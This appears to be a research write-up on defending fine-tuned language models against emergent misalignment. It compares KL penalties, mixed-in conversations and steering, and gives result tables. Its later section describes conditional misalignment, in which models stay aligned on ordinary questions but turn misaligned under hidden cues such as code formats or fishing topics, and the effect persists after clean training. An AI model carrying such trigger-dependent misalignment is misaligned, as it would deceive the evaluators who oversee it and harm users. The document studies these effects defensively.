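*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared defenses that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. A good defense had to prevent broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow bad behavior.

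One defense penalizes drift from the original model:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities are from those of the original model $\theta_0$. Penalizing it limits changes in behavior more directly than Kim and colleagues' weight averaging. But Kaczér and colleagues compute it on the training examples, so the penalty also limits how much the model learns the narrow behavior in them.

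Another defense mixes ordinary conversations into the training data. The simplest version picks them at random. A better one selects conversations that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, using

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several misaligned models, none of them trained on the dataset in question, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Many of the top-scoring conversations were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version leaves them out.

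The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. A good defense keeps the first percentage low and the second high.

| Defense | Code: general | Code: in domain | Medical: general | Medical: in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
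| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 53.2 | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| Steering toward "evil" in training | 0.1 | 51.3 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| 5% random conversations | 0.6 | 51.7 | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| 5% selected conversations | 0.3 | 52.8 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

In the code runs, a weak KL penalty removed 87% of the broad misalignment with almost no loss of task performance. In the medical advice runs, the same penalty removed only about half, and stronger penalties suppressed the bad medical advice too. Early stopping had likewise worked for most of the code runs but none of the medical ones.

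Mixing in selected conversations worked for both. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 270 extra conversations were enough to separate bad medical advice from general misalignment, so the link between them isn't a fixed property of medical advice. The model probably becomes broadly misaligned partly because nothing in the original data penalizes it. The added conversations supply that penalty, which a lower learning rate would not do.

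Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the fine-tuned model's internal activations and the original model's. This had almost no effect, even when they varied the penalty's weight a hundredfold. The penalty may have been too weak at every weight they tried, so keeping activations close to the original might still help.

How much these methods impair learning depends on what else a customer wants to teach. In one harmless task, the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the task's harder levels, but with the KL penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) the model stayed at 0–1%. The same penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. Steering toward "evil" did no harm on the Faroese questions either, but in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy fell from 66% before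 training to 38% with steering, while ordinary training raised it to 91%. Mixing in conversations did not impair learning on any of these tasks.

Larger models may need more added data. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned on medical advice, adding 5% selected conversations only reduced misalignment from 35.4% to 7.9%, while adding 50% reduced it to 0.4%. The scores for the misalignment datasets come from single runs, so small differences between defenses mean little.

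### Narrow on ordinary questions only

Low misalignment rates after training on mixed data may make models look narrower than they are. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after training them on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. On the usual questions, even with 90% insecure code in the mix, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the same mix produced rates of 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

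The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. Later training on good conversations may not fully remove such an effect. In models trained on insecure code, code-related cues still triggered misalignment after 10,000 good examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean examples closely resembling the bad ones can strengthen a hidden effect of this kind, while unrelated instruction data weakens it without fully removing it.

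Kaczér and colleagues include versions of their general questions that ask for an answer in a template. If that template is close enough to the training format to act as a cue, the low average misalignment they found after training on code suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model has little hidden misalignment. For medical, legal and security advice, they asked only general questions and questions clearly within the training domain. They did not test questions in between, such as how to plan a hiking trip with a heart condition, where the model could behave much worse than its average on general questions.

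The same doubt applies to training at a low learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein ran their hostile prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, but not on the GPT-4o model they trained at 3% of the default learning rate. That model's alignment gap may be small because it learned little hostility, as DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have done by step 8, or because it learned a lot of hostility that ordinary prompts don't bring out.
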